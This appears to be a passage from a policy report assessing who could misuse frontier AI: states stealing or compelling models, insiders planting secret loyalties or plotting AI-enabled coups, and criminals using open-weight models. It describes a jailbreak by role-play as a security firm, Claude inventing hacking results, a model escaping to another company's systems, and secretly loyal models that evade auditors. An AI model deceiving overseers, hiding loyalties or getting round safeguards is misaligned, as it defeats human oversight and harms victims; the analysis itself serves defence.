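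| Compel or take over | Has legal power over the companies at the frontier | Has legal power over companies somewhat behind it | Has no leading company to compel |
| Steal | Has little need to steal from its own companies | Can use both stolen models and stolen know-how | Has capable hackers, but could use only part of what they took |

Rich countries without a leading lab fit none of the columns well. Some of them invest in labs abroad. Anthropic's backers include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which Endrias and Rozenshtein describe as passive investors from allied nations. Passive investors don't get a copy of the model, but RAND's recommended defences against state spies include vetting investors, since an owner may be able to put pressure on a company's managers.

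### Funding, building and buying

The US government has become much more willing to own parts of companies. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that it now holds stakes in 40 of them, and describes these as bids for control, unlike the rescues of past financial crises. The government can also subsidise an industry. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) describes how presidents of both parties have used a law meant for wartime mobilisation to support favoured industries, under an ever wider definition of national defence. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most such intervention, but the breadth of the law matters here whether or not the subsidies were wise.

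A government can get AI capabilities faster by buying access to a model than by building one, because it doesn't need to train anything or hire a research team. Anthropic says it was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, and the Defense Department has used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But a government that buys access gets the model on the seller's terms, and in 2026 the US government decided that one seller's terms were unacceptable.

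### Compelling a domestic company

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that all of his department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract, signed the previous summer, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to accept the new terms. Officials said that if it refused, it could lose its contract, be labelled a risk to the military's supply chain, or face an order under the Defense Production Act, according to Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). By then, Anthropic was the only company among its peers not supplying a new internal military network.

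Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Among other things, it lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that whether the law could have compelled Anthropic to comply depends on what the government demanded, and he thinks the law's ambiguities help both sides. Making a company's engineers retrain a model to do things it now refuses to do is a much bigger step than demanding early delivery of a product the company already sells, which is close to the law's original purpose.

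On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Amazon and Google are both military contractors and supply the computing that Anthropic runs on, so Hegseth's ban could have shut the company down.

The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of the US military code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier with no notice and no chance to reply. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) normally gives a company 30 days' notice and lets it appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. Before 2026, the only publicly reported use of either law was against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

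Endrias and Rozenshtein predicted in March that the designation would fail in court. They argued that Congress wrote section 3252 to deal with hostile foreign suppliers who might sabotage equipment, whereas Anthropic had openly stated its restrictions in a contract the Pentagon signed. They also pointed out that the government had called Claude essential and dangerous in the same week. But they accepted that the Pentagon had a legitimate concern about relying on a supplier that could restrict what the military did during an operation.

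The courts have split over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. A Pentagon official then said the company was still a designated risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Its majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, according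 to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Endrias and Rozenshtein were therefore right about the law they analysed most closely, but so far wrong about the outcome, since the military can still exclude Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

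None of this gave the government an unrestricted version of Claude, and the pressure may have worked mainly on other companies. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which other developers will have noticed. OpenAI announced its own classified contract the day after Hegseth's announcement. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but Endrias and Rozenshtein report a debate over whether the published wording amounts to much more than "all lawful use". If it doesn't, OpenAI gave the government most of what Anthropic had refused. A state with several leading labs needs only one of them to agree, so one company's refusal is not in itself a barrier to the state.

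A government could also take over a company outright. The US Constitution lets the federal government seize private property, including shares, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, gives the example of a company with 100 million shares, which the government could take over for $200 million if each share were worth $2. Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it went public, but Porcaro suggests that the government might manage to pay far less. The government would then control the weights, contracts and computers, but it could not force the researchers to stay, and a company that lost its best researchers would fall behind quite quickly.

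Other governments have similar or stronger powers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. RAND warns that its security advice mostly assumes the thief is foreign. Companies will find it much harder to protect their models in a country whose intelligence services act against domestic targets.

### Stealing a model's weights

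States that can't compel a foreign company can try to rob it. For its 2024 study of weight theft, RAND interviewed around 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and identified 38 distinct ways to attack (*attack vectors*). It sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing stolen login details
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the security system altogether
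- attacks specific to AI systems
- reaching protected data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
- physical access, up to and including a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

The experts thought eight of the 38 attack methods were probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company that had prepared only for ordinary criminals might not have considered these eight. The categories of attack are also largely independent, so excellent software security does nothing to stop a bribed employee.

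RAND warns that the cost of an attack is a poor guide to how safe a company is from states, because states build tools once and use them many times. If an agency spends $5 million on a way into a common piece of software and uses it against 50 targets, each use costs $100,000 on average, and attacking one more target costs almost nothing extra.

### Stealing know-how

A state may be more interested in how a company trains its models than in any one model. In the second RAND study, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how *algorithmic insights*, meaning new techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such improvements have been halving the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The study lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the earlier work. Most come from that work,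 but six are new, including risks from former employees and drawing secrets out of someone in conversation.

Know-how is harder to contain than a model's weights. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers, limit how fast data leaves, and look for unusually large transfers. An important idea may fit into a few sentences. The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, was simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Many more people need to know a training method than need to copy the weights, and they discuss it in documents, meetings and messages. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of it by studying the finished product. The company can cancel employees' passes when they leave, but they still remember what they learned.

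In a 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how feasible different attacks on AI companies were. The experts judged several feasible even for amateurs, mostly because those attacks depend on the company's own mistakes. They worried most about human intelligence, the gathering of secrets from people. If a researcher talks too freely at a conference, for example, a state may not need its best hackers.

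A government that steals a training method can apply it to every model it builds afterwards, provided it is equipped to use the method. China is, but North Korea mostly isn't. The advantage can be short-lived, though, because other researchers may discover the same method within weeks and publish it.

### How well the companies are protected

Both studies define five security levels, each meant to stop attackers at the matching operational capacity level, from OC1 to OC5. The levels are cumulative, and the table lists a few of the measures each one adds.

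| Level | Meant to stop | For weights | Extra measures for know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 | Access logs, multifactor login, encryption where practical | Monitoring software on important devices |
| 2 | OC2 | Storage on servers only, tracking of copies | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | OC3 | Interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider-threat programme | Formal compartments, no personal devices for research |
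| 4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use | No remote work, government-style clearance, on-site living quarters |

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching level 5 for weights was "currently not possible". The experts disagreed about the higher levels, much more than about the lower ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's highest-priority operation.

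The 2026 study suggests that most frontier developers might already have the measures for levels 1 and 2, and could probably start on level 3 now. On that evidence, the typical leading company can probably keep out amateurs and opportunists, has partial protection against organised criminals and its own staff, and can't count on stopping a capable state that has made the theft a priority. This is an informed guess, because outsiders can't inspect the companies' defences, and a company may protect its weights much better than its know-how.

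Better protection would cost money and could also slow research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, and levels 4 and 5 restrict whom they can talk to, where they can work and where they can travel. If only one company accepted these limits, it could fall behind its competitors. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, looked at how seven American compliance schemes, in fields such as nuclear power and chemicals, dealt with comparable problems. They conclude that binding standards enforced by the government would protect best against hostile states but would also burden industry the most.

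They also consider making good security a condition of selling AI to the federal government. This would be less burdensome but would cover only companies that want federal business. The dispute with Anthropic shows another weakness, because a government that has banned a company from its contracts can't use those contracts to improve the company's security.

### Using models that belong to others

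States can misuse AI models they don't own. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described how hackers had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

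Anthropic said that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign. If that figure measured labour saved, people would be doing only 10% to 20% of the work, so the same team could run five to ten times as many campaigns.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign, but cybersecurity critics are sceptical* reported that several security specialists were unconvinced. One of them, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic's own findings give the doubters some support. It reported that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work, so somebody had to check its claims. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. Hackers have used automatic scanning tools for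 decades, and a scanner can perform most of the steps in an attack while contributing little of the skill.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing both that Claude is capable and that the company catches people who abuse it. Still, its admission about invented findings is unflattering, and critics mostly disputed how automated the campaign was rather than whether it happened. The evidence supports a substantial saving in labour for this group, but not a fivefold or tenfold one.

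A group linked to China chose an American model even though China has strong models of its own, presumably because it thought the extra capability was worth the risk of being detected. Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts because the group used the model through Anthropic's service. If the group had run an open-weight or stolen model on its own computers, no developer would have been monitoring its use.

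State hackers can also succeed without AI. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers broke into a developer's computer at the company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They then altered the software so that Bybit staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer handed over control of the funds.

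None of these steps required an advanced AI model, and North Korea had carried out large thefts before such models were widely available. The FBI also blamed it for the theft of about $620 million from Ronin, a network used by an online game, in March 2022. Crediting the whole $1.5 billion to AI would therefore greatly overstate the uplift. Analysts who ask the usual question about uplift could also miss the risk that an attacker with no advanced model takes advantage of one that the victim has installed and trusted.

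The Bybit theft alone brought in roughly two to four times North Korea's alleged annual spending on cyber operations, based on the estimate that RAND cites. Turning stolen cryptocurrency into cash is slow, and exchanges freeze some of it. Even so, the theft added enough money that a rating of North Korea's resources made in January 2025 would have needed revision by March. Its main shortages are more likely to be chips and skilled people than cash.

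### Treating a state as one actor

A country may not have a single set of preferences, so the common analysts' shorthand that "China" or "the United States" wants a capability can mislead, as the dispute over Claude shows. Hegseth first threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military and then moved to exclude it. American forces reportedly used its technology in Iran hours after the president announced the ban. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after labelling it a risk. The Treasury Department announced that it would drop Anthropic's products because of a social media post by the president that, according to Endrias and Rozenshtein, had no apparent basis in statute. A single willingness score for the US government would have been wrong about at least one of these actions.

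An attack attributed to a "state-sponsored" group may be the work of officers following orders, contractors with a broad assignment, or criminals whom officials tolerate. These groups have different budgets and respond to different threats. Sanctions or a diplomatic protest may persuade a foreign ministry but have no effect on a contractor paid for each successful break-in. It is better to profile the particular agency or group and separately estimate whether its government would restrain it.

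It is sometimes reasonable to treat the state as a unit, but not for every operation. If a country's leaders have made stealing a model their top priority, for example, its agencies will probably cooperate and share what they get.

### What a thief needs besides the weights

According to RAND, a thief needs enough compute and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, to run stolen weights. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Misuse therefore becomes feasible once the weights are stolen, as RAND says, but the amount of misuse depends on the thief's chips and staff.

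A two-terabyte model would fill the memory of 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, and North Korea could plausibly obtain that many. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, a hacking campaign that used a billion tokens would cost roughly $5,000. Using the model to read 100 billion tokens of intercepted messages a day would cost about $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year, and would take far more than 25 chips. A sanctioned state would also pay more for smuggled hardware. Stealing a model could therefore give a poor state a serious hacking tool without giving it a national surveillance system.

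Governments also need staff, a requirement that is easier to overlook, to keep the computers running, remove the model's refusals, connect it to other software and judge whether its answers are right. A few good engineers may be enough for hacking, where a failed attempt is usually obvious, but weapons work needs specialists who can recognise a plausible mistake before it wastes months of work.

The stolen copy also goes out of date as its developer releases better models, so the thief must either steal again or train an improved version. A rival with its own AI industry can train one, and can also study the stolen model to improve its own models. A poor state will probably have to keep using the copy it has, although an old model may still be good enough to use against targets that haven't updated their defences.

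## Leaders and insiders who could turn AI against their own institutions

A foreign government that steals a model still has to find the chips and engineers to run it. The chief executive of the company that built the model already has both, and many of the company's staff have at least some access to the model. These insiders have almost nothing left to acquire, so analysts have to examine what restrains them, whether that is the law, their colleagues, a rival or the fear of discovery.

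RAND's scale of operational capacity is little help for assessing leaders and insiders, because one engineer with the right permissions can do things that ten professional intruders can't. A chief executive may also be able to change those permissions.

### What a seizure of power has always needed

The best-known account of how leaders could abuse this position is *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take power illegitimately. In the past, anyone who seized a country needed soldiers to hold the streets, officials to run the ministries, and engineers to keep the weapons and power stations working. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on the same subject, points out that soldiers could refuse orders and officials could work slowly without openly refusing.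 If AI systems can do this work, a leader no longer has to win over the people who used to do it.

Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along with it is only about 8%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to 77%. These numbers are invented, and real people don't decide independently, since each watches what the others do. Copies of a single AI model are far less independent still. If one copy would obey an unlawful order, the rest probably would too, so an army run by one model has closer to one potential dissenter than to thousands.

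AI won't replace all three groups at the same speed. It already does a lot of programming. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect automation to reach the US federal workforce "sooner or later". Soldiers will probably be last, because replacing them takes large numbers of drones or robots as well as software.

### The three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such a coup easier: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest models.

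A rule that sounds sensible could make AI systems openly loyal to a leader. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that it isn't obviously unreasonable for the executive branch's robots to obey the president. But human officers are supposed to refuse unlawful orders, and a system that obeys whoever is in charge would carry them out. Designers could tell it to follow only legitimate orders, but they would have to specify what a president may legitimately do, which lawyers often dispute.

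*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a *secret loyalty* when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. A narrow loyalty might produce one fixed response to one trigger, while a model with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities to help the actor in every conversation and choose how to do it.

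In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, nobody meant to create the behaviour, so it wasn't a secret loyalty. But it shows that a model can reach the public with a bias towards its owner's opinions.

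Researchers have also created narrow loyalties on purpose. The research agenda describes a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 to favour a chosen actor under specific conditions. With a realistic level of access, auditors who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a conference paper, treats such results as proof of concept. Nobody yet knows whether current methods can produce broad loyalties, which would be much more useful for a coup.

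*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm from a hidden loyalty. The model must learn the loyalty its principal intended, conceal it, and have enough ability and access to act on it. According to the essay, the first condition is met or nearly met, and the third will probably be met once AI systems can do AI research on their own, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. Concealment is the least certain condition, because a developer can read much of a model's reasoning and control whom it communicates with, which is not possible with a human spy. These methods may stop working as models become more capable.

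A few staff at an AI company may have exclusive access to a new model for months before its release, sometimes in a version without trained refusals. If the model is very good at hacking, planning or designing weapons, they have an advantage over everyone who might try to stop them. Unlike other exclusive leads, this one may belong to a handful of people inside a company whose own board doesn't know what they are doing with it.

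### A company head, a head of state and a military official

In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes a military coup, in which officers overthrow the government, from an executive coup, in which a leader already in office removes the checks on that office. A company head starts with neither an army nor a public office, so military officers, political leaders and company heads would each need to take different first steps.

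| | Company head | Head of state | Military official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Early access to new models, and authority over security staff | Legal command of the army, police and civil service | Direct command of armed units |
| Likely first step | Use an unreleased model in private | Make government AI systems follow the leader's orders | Bring obedient AI systems into their own units |
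| People AI could replace | Engineers and security staff | Officials, and later soldiers | Soldiers and junior officers |
| What they still lack | Armed force and legal authority | Control over how companies train models | Control of other units, and a claim to rule |
| Who could stop them | The board, staff, rival companies and the state | Courts, legislators, voters and AI suppliers | Superiors, other services and AI suppliers |

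*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, is the most detailed scenario about a company head. In July 2027, the chief executive of a fictional company, OpenBrain, starts to fear losing control of the company. The executive uses a highly capable, unmonitored AI assistant to get past the company's security and secretly makes each new generation of models loyal to the executive. After these models spread through the economy, they manipulate public debate and help the executive neutralise competitors through government-ordered mergers.

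The early steps are fairly plausible. *AI Integrity* notes that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as business and influence internal reviews. It cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of the results of concentrated power without accountability. All three were cases of fraud, which is far less extreme than taking over a country, but they show that executives can deceive outsiders for years. Theranos, which sold blood tests that didn't work, is the most instructive example because two junior employees who had seen the laboratory's results helped expose it. If AI systems had run the laboratory, there might have been no such witnesses.

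The later steps are much harder, because a company has no army. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that an AI company probably could not build up physical force, secretly or gradually, without the government noticing and stepping in. It argues that a company head would do better to work through the state, for example by running a partly nationalised company that the military depends on. The company head's chances therefore depend heavily on how closely the government watches its suppliers and whether a senior politician is willing to help.

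A head of state already has the force that the company head lacks, so the essay considers this the easiest route. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes four ways AI could extend what a US president can do, through emergency powers, law enforcement, control of information and national security operations. In a fifth, AI could apply the president's preferences directly to decisions across the executive branch that thousands of officials now make. A president who used AI this way might not have to break any law at first, so subordinates would have no clear moment to refuse.

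Courts and legislatures could still intervene, though often slowly. In the dispute over Anthropic, a judge took about a month to block the president's February order, and the wider legal fight was still going on in October. Refusals to carry out orders can work faster. In December 2024 South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, but they didn't prevent lawmakers from voting within hours to lift it. Machines ordered to seal the building might have prevented the vote. China's leader already faces weaker checks, and according to the essay, the main remaining step there would be to replace enough subordinates with obedient AI.

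A military official would probably find a coup harder than a president would. An officer may command drones or AI planning systems, but someone else trains those systems, and other branches of the armed forces have their own. Coups also tend to succeed by convincing everyone else that resistance is hopeless, which a general with one loyal unit would struggle to do. AI could make a military coup less likely if military systems accepted orders only through the lawful chain of command. But that design would make a coup by the president easier, because the president is at the top of that chain. Systems that also check whether an order is lawful would help prevent both kinds of coup.

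### Infiltrators, radicalised staff and principled leakers

Staff below the top can't rewrite the company's rules, but *AI Integrity* points out that junior researchers and engineers work directly with training data and weights, and that their actions are less visible than an executive's. It considers insiders moderately likely to tamper with a model, though less likely than states. A state can also act through insiders, by recruiting an employee or sending someone to apply for a job. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* expects several states to have agents inside the leading companies by the time AI research is automated.

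Vetting before hiring might catch an infiltrator, who has hostile intentions from the start, but it does nothing about an employee who becomes an extremist or develops a grudge years later. Companies can watch for unusual activity on work devices, though this reveals much more about what people do than why they do it. The threat of prosecution deters some insiders, but *AI Integrity* notes a possible gap in the law. US economic espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably charge other insiders under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and no court seems to have tested whether that act covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access.

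Leaks don't require malice or much skill. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* describes how a strong Mistral model leaked in January 2024. Mistral had reportedly shared the full model with a few other firms, and an employee of one of them leaked it. Meta's LLaMA appeared on the message board 4chan a week after Meta announced it, although Meta had planned to release it slowly to researchers and partners. Both companies' insiders included people they didn't employ.

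Someone who fears concentrated power has a particular reason to leak a model, because publishing the weights would immediately end a chief executive's sole control of a dangerous capability. It would also give that capability to every criminal who can run the model, without safeguards, and the release couldn't be undone. Leaking could be reasonable if a coup were imminent, but someone who sees only part of the company can't easily judge whether one is. Telling a regulator or a journalist what the executive is doing would do far less damage, so safe ways to report such conduct help protect a company against leaks.

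### Do rivals and history make this unlikely?

One of the better reasons for optimism is that there are several leading AI companies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that one person is unlikely to corrupt every company's models at once, so a government that distrusted one model could have other companies' models check its work. Auditors also know roughly whom to suspect. The essay counts about 25 high-priority principals, such as company heads and senior officials, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if we include every insider with access to training.

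This protection fails if one company gets so far ahead that nobody else's model is good enough to check its work. According to the essay, that is more likely than not, because AI progress is likely to accelerate. The evidence so far is more reassuring, as even open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months in 2026. But a few months would matter more if AI research became much faster. Rivals' models also offer little protection against a president whose AI systems are openly loyal.

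Stable, wealthy democracies have also had very few military coups, which offers some reassurance. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that coups are the wrong event to look at, because elected leaders more often take control through steps that look legal, citing Hitler, Putin and Erdoğan among its examples. It adds that Chile was a stable democracy until 1973, and that a leader who expects to face voters in two years has less reason for restraint if AI could make their power permanent before then. These are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the historical record, but they don't establish that the risk is high, and the essay gives no estimate of its own.

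A would-be dictator also has to trust the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system to keep that power, since few humans would be left to control it. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but an overconfident or frightened one might go ahead, and the misuse could then lead to humans losing control of the AI.

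### Checks on leaders in 2026

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several institutions. They also want governments to require that military AI follow the law. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that executives should face the same access controls as everyone else, and that governments should buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than the company being tested. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests monitoring what staff ask internal AI systems to do, because a plotter would have to give fairly specific instructions. Monitoring only works against a chief executive if someone the executive can't dismiss reads the records.

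Some of these measures conflict with ordinary security. Splitting research into compartments, as RAND recommends, makes an infiltrator's job harder but leaves fewer employees able to notice a leader's misconduct. Some readers of *AI-enabled coups* also worried that leaders could use "coup prevention" as an excuse to install their allies.

Company policies have so far dealt mainly with weaker insiders. Anthropic's safety policy, as updated in May 2025, committed the company to protecting against "basic insider risk" under the security standard it then applied. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders, a group that includes many of the people who could do the most harm. It defined them as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the model weights.

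A board can dismiss a chief executive but may be unable to enforce the decision. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI had been doing the staff's work, that threat would have put little pressure on the board, and the outcome might have depended on whether the AI systems followed Altman's instructions or the board's. A board that wants to keep its authority therefore needs to control who can instruct those systems before any dispute begins.

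*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that whistleblower law still had gaps in August 2026. The federal law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. An OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model under test might break out and reach another company's systems, as happened in 2026, might have had no protection for warning the government. Employees also risk losing money. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which backed down after press coverage.

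California's SB 53 protects some AI workers, but only for warnings about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. An employee who discovered that a chief executive was training a model to be secretly loyal to the executive might struggle to show that the risk met this threshold, because the model might do no visible damage for years.

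Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to AI employees. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and included contractors. Sayidali and colleagues consider these the strongest proposals so far. Both proposals would suit the secret-loyalty case much better than SB 53 does, because an employee could report a danger without first identifying a crime. But they still rely on an employee noticing the danger. As AI takes over more of a company's research, fewer people will be able to notice it, and outside auditors will need direct access to the training records.

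## Criminals, terrorists and lone attackers

Criminals, terrorists and lone attackers can't build a frontier AI model, because even the richest of them lack the chips and researchers. They rely on what others release, sell or fail to protect. How they would use a dangerous capability depends on their goals.

### What each group wants

Most criminals want money, and they prefer methods that they can repeat on many victims. AI is useful to them mainly because it lets them do this at little extra cost. Killing people seldom makes them money, and a gang that made money by shutting down a power grid would attract far more attention from police and soldiers than one that quietly stole the same amount.

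Terrorists usually want publicity for a cause. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, gives several reasons why few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. Bombs and assassinations attract attention with much less effort, and a contagious disease could kill a group's own supporters. Al-Qaeda and ISIS directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which doesn't normally spread from person to person. Lack of money doesn't usually hold terrorists back. The 9/11 attacks cost al-Qaeda about $900,000 after adjusting for inflation, out of an income of around $30 million a year.

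A few groups and individuals, such as doomsday cults and some extremists who believe people should not be born, want mass death. Lone attackers may be more willing than organised groups to kill at random, since they have fewer allies to worry about. Almost all the experts Righetti consulted thought the wish to start an epidemic was exceptionally rare, though several could imagine an attempt once in a generation.

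Public records are a poor guide to how many people have such intentions. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country probably intend to use it. Police may stop a plot without announcing it, and some plotters give up before anyone notices.

### Four routes to a capability

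These groups can misuse a developer's service, run an open-weight model, buy help from other criminals or find a government to sponsor them.

| Route | What it costs the attacker | Where someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing a hosted service | A subscription or a fee per use, and new accounts after each ban | At the developer, which can see every request |
| Running an open-weight model without safeguards | Rented or purchased computers, and some technical skill | At the hosting company, or nowhere if the attacker owns the computers |
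| Buying criminal services | A fee or a share of the takings, and the risk of dealing with a fraud or an informer | In criminal markets and payment records |
| State sponsorship | Little money, but much of the group's independence | In the sponsor's communications, payments and training camps |

Hosted services are the easiest to use. The Decoder, a technology news site, mentions research on terrorist groups that got past the safeguards of commercial chatbots to plan attacks. Criminals are more likely to be detected on these services than lone attackers are. A fraudster who repeats a scheme thousands of times gives the developer many chances to notice it, while someone planning a single attack may ask only a few questions, which could easily pass for a student's.

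An open-weight model removes most of that risk, since its developer can't monitor how people use it. Users can also remove its refusals, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A group doesn't need a member who knows how to do this, because anyone can use a copy that someone else has altered. Some models barely need altering. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the safety measures of the open models it tested largely ineffective.

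Open models can also be much cheaper than closed ones. On hacking tasks that both models could solve reliably, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. The gap was smaller in another pairing, where Opus 4.6 cost about $15 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6. But an attacker who chooses an open model has to settle for a less capable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open models trail the best closed ones on hacking by four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven.

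Buying a service lets a group skip the technical work. Sellers have some reason to turn terrorists away, because a massacre would bring far more police attention than an ordinary fraud. But a seller can only do this if they know who the customer is and what the customer plans.

A state sponsor can provide laboratories, controlled materials and a safe place to work, which no AI model can. But most sponsors fear retaliation, and would probably refuse to hand over a contagious disease that might reach their own population. A sponsored group is therefore likely to be more capable than an independent one, but less free to attempt mass killing.

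### What criminals can do with an open model

Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and an attacker who studies the fix may work out the flaw. This used to take expertise and time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, a study for Epoch AI, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could do it alone. They used Z.ai's GLM 5.3, and according to Anthropic, Z.ai had set out to copy American cyber skills for that model.

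The researchers chose six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and gave GLM 5.3 only information that was public when each version came out. The model produced a working attack on all six. Each attack could make a user lose files from their computer just by visiting a web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute.

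That price applies only after the set-up is done. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, or at least $17,000 per version. Few unsophisticated hackers, whom the researchers meant to imitate, have that budget or Epoch AI's staff. On RAND's scale, the whole project needed the budget of a criminal syndicate (OC3), while each further attack needed only an amateur's (OC1). A gang could pay for the set-up once and then sell cheap attacks to amateurs.

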